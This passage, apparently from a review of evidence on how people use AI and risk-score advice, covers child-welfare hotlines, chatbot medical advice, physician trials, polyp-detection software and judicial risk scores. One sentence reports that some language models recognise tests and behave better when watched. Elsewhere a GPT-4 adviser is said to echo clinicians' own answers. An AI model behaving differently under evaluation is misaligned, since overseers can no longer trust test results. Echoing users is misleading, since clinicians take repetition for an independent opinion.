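Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined the fault again in a later, longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, but the researchers could partly predict the errors from other features of the case, so the errors were not random. Reports with wrong scores may therefore have differed from other reports in ways unrelated to the display.

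To allow for this, they compared reports with the same correct score, accounting for the type of allegation, the screener and the month. Reports displayed with scores that were too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as correctly scored ones. If the low scores had misled screeners, these reports should have been investigated less often. Once investigated, they also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so they were probably riskier than even the correct score would have indicated.

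This is good evidence that screeners didn't follow the score blindly, but it doesn't show that the low scores had no effect. Screeners might have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker and less reassuring. Fogliato and colleagues counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. With so few reports, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could be chance. Screeners seemed to investigate these reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but both are consistent with the idea that the extra step of asking a supervisor pushed screeners into some needless investigations.

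In these studies, a "wrong" score is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, and nobody knows how often screeners caught errors of that kind. Those errors may be harder to catch, because the screener has no correct version of the data to look up. The figures on services also cover only families that were investigated, so they have the same missing-outcome problem.

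### What caseworkers said about the score

The hotline data show what screeners decided but not why. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a similar score and assigned it at random to some of the teams. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, reached a provisional decision, and only then looked at the score. Many experiments use a similar two-stage format, so the format isn't always artificial.

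A score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led them to reconsider cuts that nobody could fully explain. In the other, a score of 20 led a team not to set aside a new allegation of sexual abuse just because the child already had an open case.

Otherwise, caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own judgement and explained away those that didn't. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score seemed too high, they said it gave too much weight to old problems or a parent's drinking, or left out help the family was already getting. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. When a score seemed too low, they pointed out that it couldn't reflect the new report. In one case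 a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker guessed that without the family's history the score would have been 1.

Many of these objections were factually correct. The score did leave out the current allegation, as the caseworkers had learned in training. But they never questioned a score that matched their own judgement, although it had the same gaps. This suggests that they sometimes used the missing information as an excuse. The transcripts don't include what happened to the children, so we can't tell how often the caseworkers were right to disagree with the score.

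Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of an investigation being three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1, or about a sixth as high. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. Allegheny's screeners, whose decisions did shift towards the score, had longer to get used to it and needed permission to close the highest-scoring cases.

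*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives a reason not to dismiss a score that so rarely changes a decision as useless. It reports a randomised trial in another large Colorado county, where teams deciding which families to investigate could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. As in Douglas County, the score was based mainly on the family's history and left out the current allegation.

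When a score was available for a family, its children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Yet the teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score changed what they talked about. With the history already summarised, they seem to have paid more attention to information the score lacked, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. A study that measured only how often the teams agreed with the score would have missed this benefit.

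Hospital admissions are also an imperfect measure of abuse, since children have accidents and some abused children never see a doctor. But the developers didn't train the score to predict admissions, and caseworkers don't decide who goes to hospital, so admissions are more independent of the score and of caseworkers' decisions than removal from home is. The statistical evidence is moderate. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had specified the six kinds in advance, but not the index.

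## Checking the AI used in the study

Participants in a trust experiment may never use a working AI. Researchers often write the advice themselves, choose which answers will be wrong, and say that a computer produced it. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used simulated AI. Real systems used in studies are often older than any an organisation would now install. We need to know where the advice came from, what kinds of errors it contained, and whether anyone still uses that version.

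### Scripted advice

Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, describes a typical case. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate to a meal. They used a simulated AI that recognised this ingredient 75% of the time, rather than training a real model, because they wanted to control the type and frequency of the AI's errors.

With scripted advice, an experimenter can change the wording while keeping the errors the same. Real models can also be too accurate for this kind of experiment. Collins notes that the statistical models economists use in experiments typically predict so much better than people that participants should accept all the advice. Researchers can learn little from such a model about how people combine advice with their own judgement.

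The main drawback of scripting an AI's errors is that they may fall on cases a real system would get right. An experimenter who wants a 20% error rate can pick 20 of 100 cases at random and reverse the advice on those, but real systems tend to fail on hard or unusual cases, which people often find hard too.

Suppose 50 of the cases are easy and 50 are hard, and a participant working alone gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Assume they catch an AI error whenever they would have got that case right on their own.

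| Where the AI's 20 errors fall | Errors caught | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| At random: 10 easy cases, 10 hard | 9 + 4 = 13 | 35% |
| Mostly where people struggle: 2 easy, 18 hard | 1.8 + 7.2 = 9 | 55% |
| Mostly where people do well: 18 easy, 2 hard | 16.2 + 0.8 = 17 | 15% |

Every row has the same participant and the same AI accuracy. A scripted experiment would usually produce the first row, but a real system could produce either of the others, because software sometimes fails on cases that any person would get right. A study should therefore report how well people do alone on the cases that the AI gets wrong.

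Scripted errors may also be too easy to see. If an experimenter changes "healthy" to "cancer" on a clear scan, nothing in the picture supports the advice. When a real detector makes this mistake, the scan often contains a shadow that looks like a tumour, and a language model's mistake will also come with a fluent argument for it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians' ratings of chatbots' medical answers clearly separated better chatbots from worse ones, while laypeople rated them all favourably. Only five physicians and ten laypeople took part, and they rated answers instead of making decisions, so this is weak evidence that laypeople may miss plausible errors.

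Collins points out that researchers rarely test whether a scripted system produces the same behaviour as a real one. As a compromise, they can run a real model on many old cases and select enough of its mistakes for the experiment. This keeps the errors realistic, although they will still be more frequent than at work.

### Deceiving the participants

Scripting usually involves telling participants something false. Experimental economists effectively ban this, while psychologists allow it if they explain the truth afterwards. Collins found no rule against it in research on human-computer interaction.

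He gives two reasons for the economists' ban. First, people who suspect a trick behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, suspicious participants were less likely to go along with the group. Second, participants who learn that they were deceived may distrust the next study, a particular problem on crowd-work sites where some people take part in studies all day. The first reason matters more when applying the results elsewhere, because a participant who doubts that the AI exists may ignore advice that a nurse would accept from the hospital's own software.

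Some researchers also misstate how accurate the AI is. Collins describes a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, which was true only of the practice cases they had picked. Its accuracy on the full test set was 66.5%, and because they reversed some of its predictions, only 58.3% of the advice in the main task was right. They defended the false figure as realistic, since a model can lose accuracy on new kinds of cases. Collins replies that people who follow advice they were told is 85% accurate are behaving sensibly, so their reliance is poor evidence of a bias. The experiment may still show what a hospital can expect if its supplier overstates a model's accuracy.

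Researchers usually defend scripting the AI's advice by saying they had no other way to control its errors. Collins thinks language models have weakened this defence, because almost anyone can now build a working adviser, but he concedes that researchers lose control when they use one. The experiment by Jones and colleagues used a real language model to make the arguments but kept some control by having the researchers assign the answers.

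### Version change

Another difficulty with using a real model is that it may be obsolete by the time the study is published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. For each one that named a model in its title or abstract, it measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026.

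Randomised trials, normally the most trusted evidence, tested models that were older at publication than those in other experiments. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints (papers released before peer review). In 62% of trials, the model belonged to a family that its developer had stopped updating.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the use of outdated models more to researchers' choices than to the length of trials. Among studies of model families still under development, trials were no further behind the latest models than other study designs were. But this comparison doesn't rule out slowness as a cause, because it included only 22 trials and would miss a slow trial that began with a current model but finished after the developer had abandoned that model's family.

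Only half of the randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the version tested. "ChatGPT" is a product that has run on many different models. Under the TRIPOD-LLM reporting checklist, reproduced in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers should report the model's name and version, the dates they ran it if the model is closed, and any update together with the performance afterwards.

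The version number identifies only part of the system that users experience. A deployed adviser also has standing instructions (a prompt), a source of patient data and a screen layout, and a supplier can change any of these without changing the model. The physician trials described below suggest how much such changes can matter.

### Members of the public using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment described here on language models as advisers. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them one or two of ten written medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had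 considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

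| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action and better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds. A hospital that had looked only at the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbot users to do better.

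In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. The remaining errors came after the models had answered. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

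The models also gave inconsistent advice, which makes it harder for users to learn when to trust it. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A scripted adviser that gives everyone the same answer can't reproduce this inconsistency.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models' scores on these were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

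They also replaced the human participants with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a patient and consult the chatbot. In 300 conversations, simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, both higher rates than people achieved. Their choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the best action or none did.

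Simulated users' scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing an action, real users scored only about two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. A developer could still use simulated users to find obvious faults cheaply, but these results do not support using them to estimate how many patients will make the right decision.

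The experiment also has limits. The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25. A frightened patient might try harder or describe the problem less clearly. Participants could also read the symptoms in a text, whereas real patients have to notice them. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether people using them will do better.

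A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions before it advises. It cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. The second loss may need a different remedy, such as helping users choose between the conditions the chatbot suggests.

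### Physicians using language models

An earlier trial found a similar gap among doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

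Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but this was based on only three runs through the six cases. The researchers had also refined the prompt beforehand, so the score reflects how GPT-4 performs when skilled users prompt it.

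Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might need training in prompting the model. But *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis of physicians' chat logs in which no way of entering the case, including pasting in all of it, was associated with higher scores.

This trial is mainly of historical interest because it tested a 2023 model with physicians who had received little guidance. Several other randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning have now appeared, with more favourable results, although *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) still describes this trial as the only one.

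One of them, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, changed the task by having 92 physicians decide how to manage five patients whose details appeared in stages. Barone and colleagues report that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. The trial began in the same month as the diagnostic one, so newer technology probably doesn't explain the better result.

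*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the diagnostic trial's cases and scoring scheme with 70 clinicians, but changed the prompt and the procedure. Its customised GPT-4 gave its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's, and pointed out disagreements. A member of the research team showed clinicians how to paste in the whole case. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician went first, and 75% without AI.

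The new procedure probably helped, but other factors may have affected the comparison. The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may come from considering the case a second time. The model called GPT-4 may also have changed in the year between the trials. In the transcripts, the AI's analysis seemed to follow the answers that clinicians had pasted in, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently. A clinician could therefore mistake the AI's repetition of their own answer for a second opinion.

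*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, gave up to three possible diagnoses per case. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

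AI therefore closed about half of the gap between unaided doctors and the model, whereas in the 2023 trial it closed about a ninth. The model can't explain all of this difference, because doctors in the kidney trial saw a fixed suggestion after giving their own answer, and the comparison group didn't have the reference sources that the earlier trial's had. Bentegeac and colleagues say that live access to a chatbot alongside other sources might not bring the same benefit. They also cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without.

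The kidney trial also recorded how doctors responded to individual suggestions. When a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the published percentages imply that the 69 are all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk of a wrong suggestion misleading a doctor who started out right was probably higher than one in 69.

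### Deciding whether an old result still applies

An old result may still hold for a newer model if it is mainly about people. Patients will probably leave out symptoms they don't know are important, whichever chatbot they use. The 2023 trial still shows that a doctor can have access to an accurate model and gain little from it. But the trial's 2-point difference is almost no help to a hospital estimating the benefit of a 2026 product.

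When the model's accuracy matters, the first step is to run the new version on the original cases, which requires no participants. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on the same 45 cases, running each case ten times per model. The repeats show whether a model's advice for the same patient varies. An organisation could run the same test after every update, including changes to the prompt.

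The results allow a rough forecast of how doctors would perform with a newer model. Suppose doctors get 25 of 100 cases right alone, and the old model is right in 60 of the other 75. If doctors adopt half of those correct answers, they get 30 more cases right, for a total of 55. If a new model is right in 70 of the 75 and doctors still adopt half of its correct answers, their total rises to 60. Ten more correct answers from the model therefore give doctors five more. This simplified estimate ignores right answers that doctors give up after bad advice.

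Evaluators also need to check which errors are new after an update. Suppose the old version fails on 20 cases, and staff have learned to recognise all of them. The updated version fails on only 10, but the old version got six of these right. Staff who still check only the cases they know to be a problem will catch four errors and miss six, when before the update they missed none. Their decisions are therefore worse with the more accurate version, at least until they learn its new weaknesses.

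If an update changes how the system talks to people, for instance by making it ask more questions, earlier measurements of how often users rely on it may no longer apply, and the organisation needs to test it with users again. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. Such a trial would have to record which version each participant used, because an average across versions may not be accurate for any of them.

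Rerunning published cases is less reliable if the new model was trained on them and their answers, so it is safer to keep some cases private, as Goh and colleagues did. Safety researchers have also found that some language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they recognise a test. We can't tell from that evidence whether models diagnose written cases differently from real ones. But a tidy exam question is easy to recognise as a test, so the set of cases should include requests copied from everyday work, with their typing errors and missing details.

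## Checking the workplace and the passage of time

Even a study that uses real staff, realistic cases and the current version of the software may last only one afternoon in a quiet room. Participants usually work alone, have no other tasks, and finish before the novelty of the software wears off. The table lists what such a session leaves out and what to ask about it.

| Left out of a short session | What to ask of the study |
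|---|---|
| Competing work | What else did participants have to do, and what happened to that work when they stopped to check the advice? |
| Colleagues and supervisors | Did participants decide alone, and who else sees or shares the decision at work? |
| Rules on overriding | What did participants have to do to reject the advice, and what must staff do? |
| Equipment faults | How often did the system give no answer or a late one, and do the results include those cases? |
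| Months of use | How long had participants used the system, and was the effect the same at the end as at the start? |

If a nurse gets 40 alerts in an eight-hour shift and needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes two hours. On a ward, those two hours come out of the time for patients, which doesn't happen in an experiment. The nurse will probably check fewer alerts than you would expect from the experiment, or check them all and neglect something else. A study that only counts responses to alerts would not record the neglected work.

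Other people can change the result in either direction. Colleagues may catch an error, but the second pilot in the cockpit experiments didn't. Rules can also make it harder to disagree with the AI in one direction than in the other. On the child abuse hotline, staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree only when they wanted to close a high-scoring case.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example of how equipment and workflow can affect an accurate system. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. The nurses were using a Google program to screen retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In tests on past photographs, the program had been about as accurate as specialists.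 It could also give a result within minutes, while patients had often waited weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

In the first six months, the program rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs for poor quality. Many clinics took photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, which makes it harder to photograph the retina clearly. Nurses were frustrated when the program rejected photographs that they thought a person could read. Patients with a rejected photograph were told to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they didn't want to send them on a needless journey. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the program ran on a remote server.

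Accuracy figures usually cover only the cases a system grades. If a program detects 90% of diseased eyes in the photographs it accepts but rejects 21% of all photographs, it detects about 0.90 × 0.79 = 71% of diseased eyes, assuming rejected photographs show disease as often as the others. Finding disease in the patients whose photographs were rejected depends on their making a second trip.

Cameras and software have changed since 2019, so the 21% figure is no guide to a current product. It also came from a few clinics in one country. But the faults had little to do with how well the program recognised disease, so a larger set of test photographs would not have revealed them.

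### Polyp detection, from trials to routine use

Researchers have studied polyp-detection software for colonoscopy in more settings than almost any other kind of decision support. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. The software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it.

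The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy.

Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials of such software. According to the summary in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the detection rate was 36.7% without the software and 44.7% with it. In trials where patients had two examinations in a row, the first examination missed 35.3% of adenomas without the software and 16.1% with it. The trials involved real colonoscopies on patients, so they avoid most of the problems of a browser experiment.

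Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues then tried the software in ordinary practice, installing a product called GI Genius in Stanford's largest outpatient unit for three months (*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, 2023). The doctors received the standard training and small reminder signs on their monitors, but nobody told them what the researchers expected to find. They switched the software on in 97% of eligible colonoscopies.

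The 24 doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies, compared with 41.8% of the same number of earlier ones. To allow for changes unrelated to the software, the researchers also tracked five units that didn't have it. After this adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with the software, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 1.56.

Ladabaum and colleagues did not find a benefit, but their study was too small to show that there was none. From a baseline of 41.8%, their range runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 11, which includes the 8-point gain in the pooled randomised trials. Their statement that the results "contrast sharply" with those of the trials is therefore too strong.

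Harsh Patel and colleagues combined eight non-randomised studies of routine use, covering 9,782 patients. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* reports that the detection rate was 44% with the software and 38% without it. The pooled ratio between the rates was 1.11, with a range from 0.97 to 1.28, so the difference could be due to chance. In a third of the studies, the rate was higher without the software.

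Some randomised trials outside the usual academic hospitals also found no gain. One tested EndoVigilant in American community practices, and MDedge's *AI-assisted colonoscopy doesn't always improve adenoma detection* reports no significant difference. Doctors in that trial found adenomas in 139 of 387 patients with the software and 142 of 382 without it, according to Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where the detection rates were 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it.

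The third trial took place in private practices in Germany, which do most of the country's screening. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, randomly assigned 933 patients to colonoscopy with or without their own program, EndoMind. The ten doctors all had more than ten years' experience. The detection rate was 34.5% with the program and 32.9% without. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 9 percentage points, and they estimated afterwards that confirming a difference as small as the one they saw would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

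But COLO-DETECT, a randomised trial during routine work at 12 NHS hospitals in England, found as large a gain as the pooled trials. According to MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy's 'Intelligent' Module Ups Polyp Detection*, doctors found adenomas in 56.6% of patients with GI Genius and 48.4% without it. The manufacturer, Medtronic, supported the study, and the doctors knew when the software was on.

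The largest study comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans. In late 2022 it bought more than 100 GI Genius devices. There were too few for every medical centre, so it allocated them at random, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath. This made for an unusually good experiment, because keen hospitals and doctors could not choose to go first.

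Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without them. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points. The researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used a device, so they counted all colonoscopies. For a hospital thinking of buying the device, this figure is more useful than one limited to colonoscopies that used it, because the hospital's doctors won't always switch it on either.

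The next table shows the results on the same scale. The ranges are approximate because several come from applying a published ratio to the detection rate without the software.

| Evidence | Software | Change in detection rate (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 pooled randomised trials | Several | +8 | +6 to +10 |
| Stanford outpatient unit | GI Genius | +3 | −4 to +11 |
| Eight non-randomised studies | Several | +4 | −1 to +11 |
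| American community practices | EndoVigilant | −1 | −8 to +6 |
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | DISCOVERY | +1 | −8 to +9 |
| German private practices | EndoMind | +2 | −5 to +8 |
| COLO-DETECT | GI Genius | +8 | +4 to +13 |
| Veterans' hospitals | GI Genius | +5 | +3 to +6 |

A gain of 5 points would fit every row except the first, whose range starts just above 5. Most of the null studies were too small to distinguish no gain from a moderate one, and the one very large study of routine use found a moderate gain. "It works in trials but not in practice" is therefore a poor summary of this evidence.

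### Why the results differ

The software probably does help less in routine use than in the average trial, and the most popular explanation is that doctors are more motivated during a trial. They have to see the boxes, so they know which patients are in the AI group, and they often know what the researchers hope to find. Soleymanjahi and colleagues list this as a limitation of the trials they pooled.

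Motivation matters because the software can only mark polyps that the camera captures. A doctor who looks behind more folds of the bowel will find more adenomas with or without the software. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that the trials may have encouraged doctors to look more carefully in the AI group, while Stanford's doctors may have relaxed because they expected the software to catch anything they missed. Lux and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who knew they were being timed took longer to withdraw the scope and found more adenomas.

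However, the doctors in the null randomised trials and in the veterans' hospitals could see the boxes too. The detection rate rose in the veterans' hospitals even though nobody had selected the doctors there for their enthusiasm. When Shinozaki and colleagues repeated their analysis of 48 trials without the 29 in which an author had ties to a manufacturer, two of the main products, including GI Genius, still raised detection. Motivation may well explain part of the 8 points, but probably not all of them.

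Perhaps Stanford's doctors needed more encouragement to use the software well. The researchers deliberately did little beyond making it available, and they think more training and discussion might have helped. They then surveyed 22 of the 24 doctors and found plenty of enthusiasm (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*). After the trial, 81% trusted the software to detect polyps shown on the screen, compared with 50% who remembered trusting it beforehand. Many disliked the false alarms, and 12 had turned off the sound.

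Before learning the results, 43% of the doctors surveyed thought the software had improved their performance, although only two thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. The results surprised 62% of those who answered a second survey. An organisation that judged the software by these questionnaires would have been much more confident in it than the detection rates justified.

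The surveys rule out hostility as the explanation but don't identify another. Six of 21 doctors agreed that the software might have led colleagues to expose the bowel less carefully, and 12 disagreed. None of the studies described here compared two ways of introducing the software, so it is unknown whether encouragement would have made a difference.

Skill is not a very convincing explanation. Stanford's detection rates were high, so its doctors may have had little to gain, but its weaker performers didn't clearly improve either. In Germany, doctors with low detection rates seemed to gain more (5.9 points, compared with 0.9 for the others), but the margin of error was about 14 points either way. The veterans' study had enough doctors to test this properly and found similar gains at every level. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network,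 study finds*, that he had expected the weaker doctors to benefit most. However, even doctors with detection rates above 65% improved.

Differences between products could explain some of the null trials, since the three described above tested three products other than GI Genius, but they can't explain why GI Genius did better in English and veterans' hospitals than at Stanford. Different software versions might explain that gap. Shinozaki and colleagues cite evidence that updates made GI Genius more sensitive. Because most trials don't report the version, they used the year of publication as a proxy, and found that trials published since 2023 showed gains similar to those in the full set. COLO-DETECT also began almost a year before the Stanford trial, so old software is a less likely explanation for Stanford's result.

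In the non-randomised studies, the software will look better than it is if doctors switch it on for patients who seem likely to have polyps, and worse if they save it for days when they are tired. Patients may also differ between the months before and after a hospital buys it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs both groups to have the same prevalence of disease. Stanford's control units help separate the software's effect from changes across the whole hospital system, but not from changes that affect only the unit with the software.

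### When a trial in a real clinic doesn't generalise

In a randomised trial in working clinics, random assignment makes the comparison fair within the clinics that took part, but the results may not hold in clinics that differ from them.

Shinozaki and colleagues list 11 randomised trials of GI Genius alone. The change in detection ranged from a gain of 15 points in a German trial to a loss of 4 in a trial across four European countries. Some of this spread is chance, because several trials were small, but the patients also differed. In COLO-DETECT, 39% of patients had symptoms, while about 94% of patients in the German private practices came for screening or follow-up. The veterans were mostly men, who tend to have more adenomas than women.

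The prevalence of adenomas affects the forecast even if the software works equally well everywhere. Shinozaki and colleagues estimate that GI Genius multiplies the detection rate by 1.15. A clinic that now finds adenomas in 25% of patients would therefore gain about 4 percentage points (25 × 0.15), and one that finds them in 50% would gain 7.5. A hospital using a published trial to forecast its own gain can assume either the same increase in points or the same ratio, and the two forecasts can differ considerably. Neither assumption is certain to hold. The veterans' hospitals started at about 51% and gained 5 points, although the ratio would predict about 7.5.

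Finding adenomas is also only a step towards preventing cancer, which can take many years to develop. Advanced growths are the kind most likely to become cancer. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found no difference in the number of these per colonoscopy, although slightly more patients examined with the program had at least one. In Germany, 74% of the adenomas found with the program were smaller than 6 millimetres, compared with 61% of those found without it. If the extra adenomas are mostly tiny ones that would never have become dangerous, finding them could prevent few cancers. Dominitz thinks there is good reason to expect a benefit, but his study found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected and lacked the data to measure advanced growths.

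### Judges and risk scores

The polyp studies mostly compare two periods or two groups of patients. To see whether people keep using advice in the same way, researchers have to follow them for years, as the legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018) did in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters of such scores predicted that courts could jail far fewer people without endangering the public, while critics predicted worse racial disparities.

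Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased. Once she accounted for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

The predictions of large benefits depended on judges releasing the defendants whom the score rated as low risk. A score can predict well and still change little if judges don't act on it. Because the effect faded, an evaluation that stopped after the first few months would also have overstated the effect in later years.

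*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, found a similar pattern in sentencing. Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of certain felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

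One reason was that the judges had goals that the score didn't reflect. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their scores were high, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and kept doing so. In a laboratory study that graded participants on how well they predicted reoffending, this leniency would have counted as a mistake.

Both studies compared cases over time or between groups without random assignment, so other changes in the courts could explain part of the results. They also don't show that reliance always declines. On the Allegheny hotline, the newer full-time screeners followed the score more closely than the veterans did, so reliance there might rise as the veterans retire. We can't predict from a single session whether reliance will rise or fall.

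### Loss of unaided skill

Months of using a system may also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres then used the software for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date.

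The researchers looked at colonoscopies done *without* the software. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The plausible range for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

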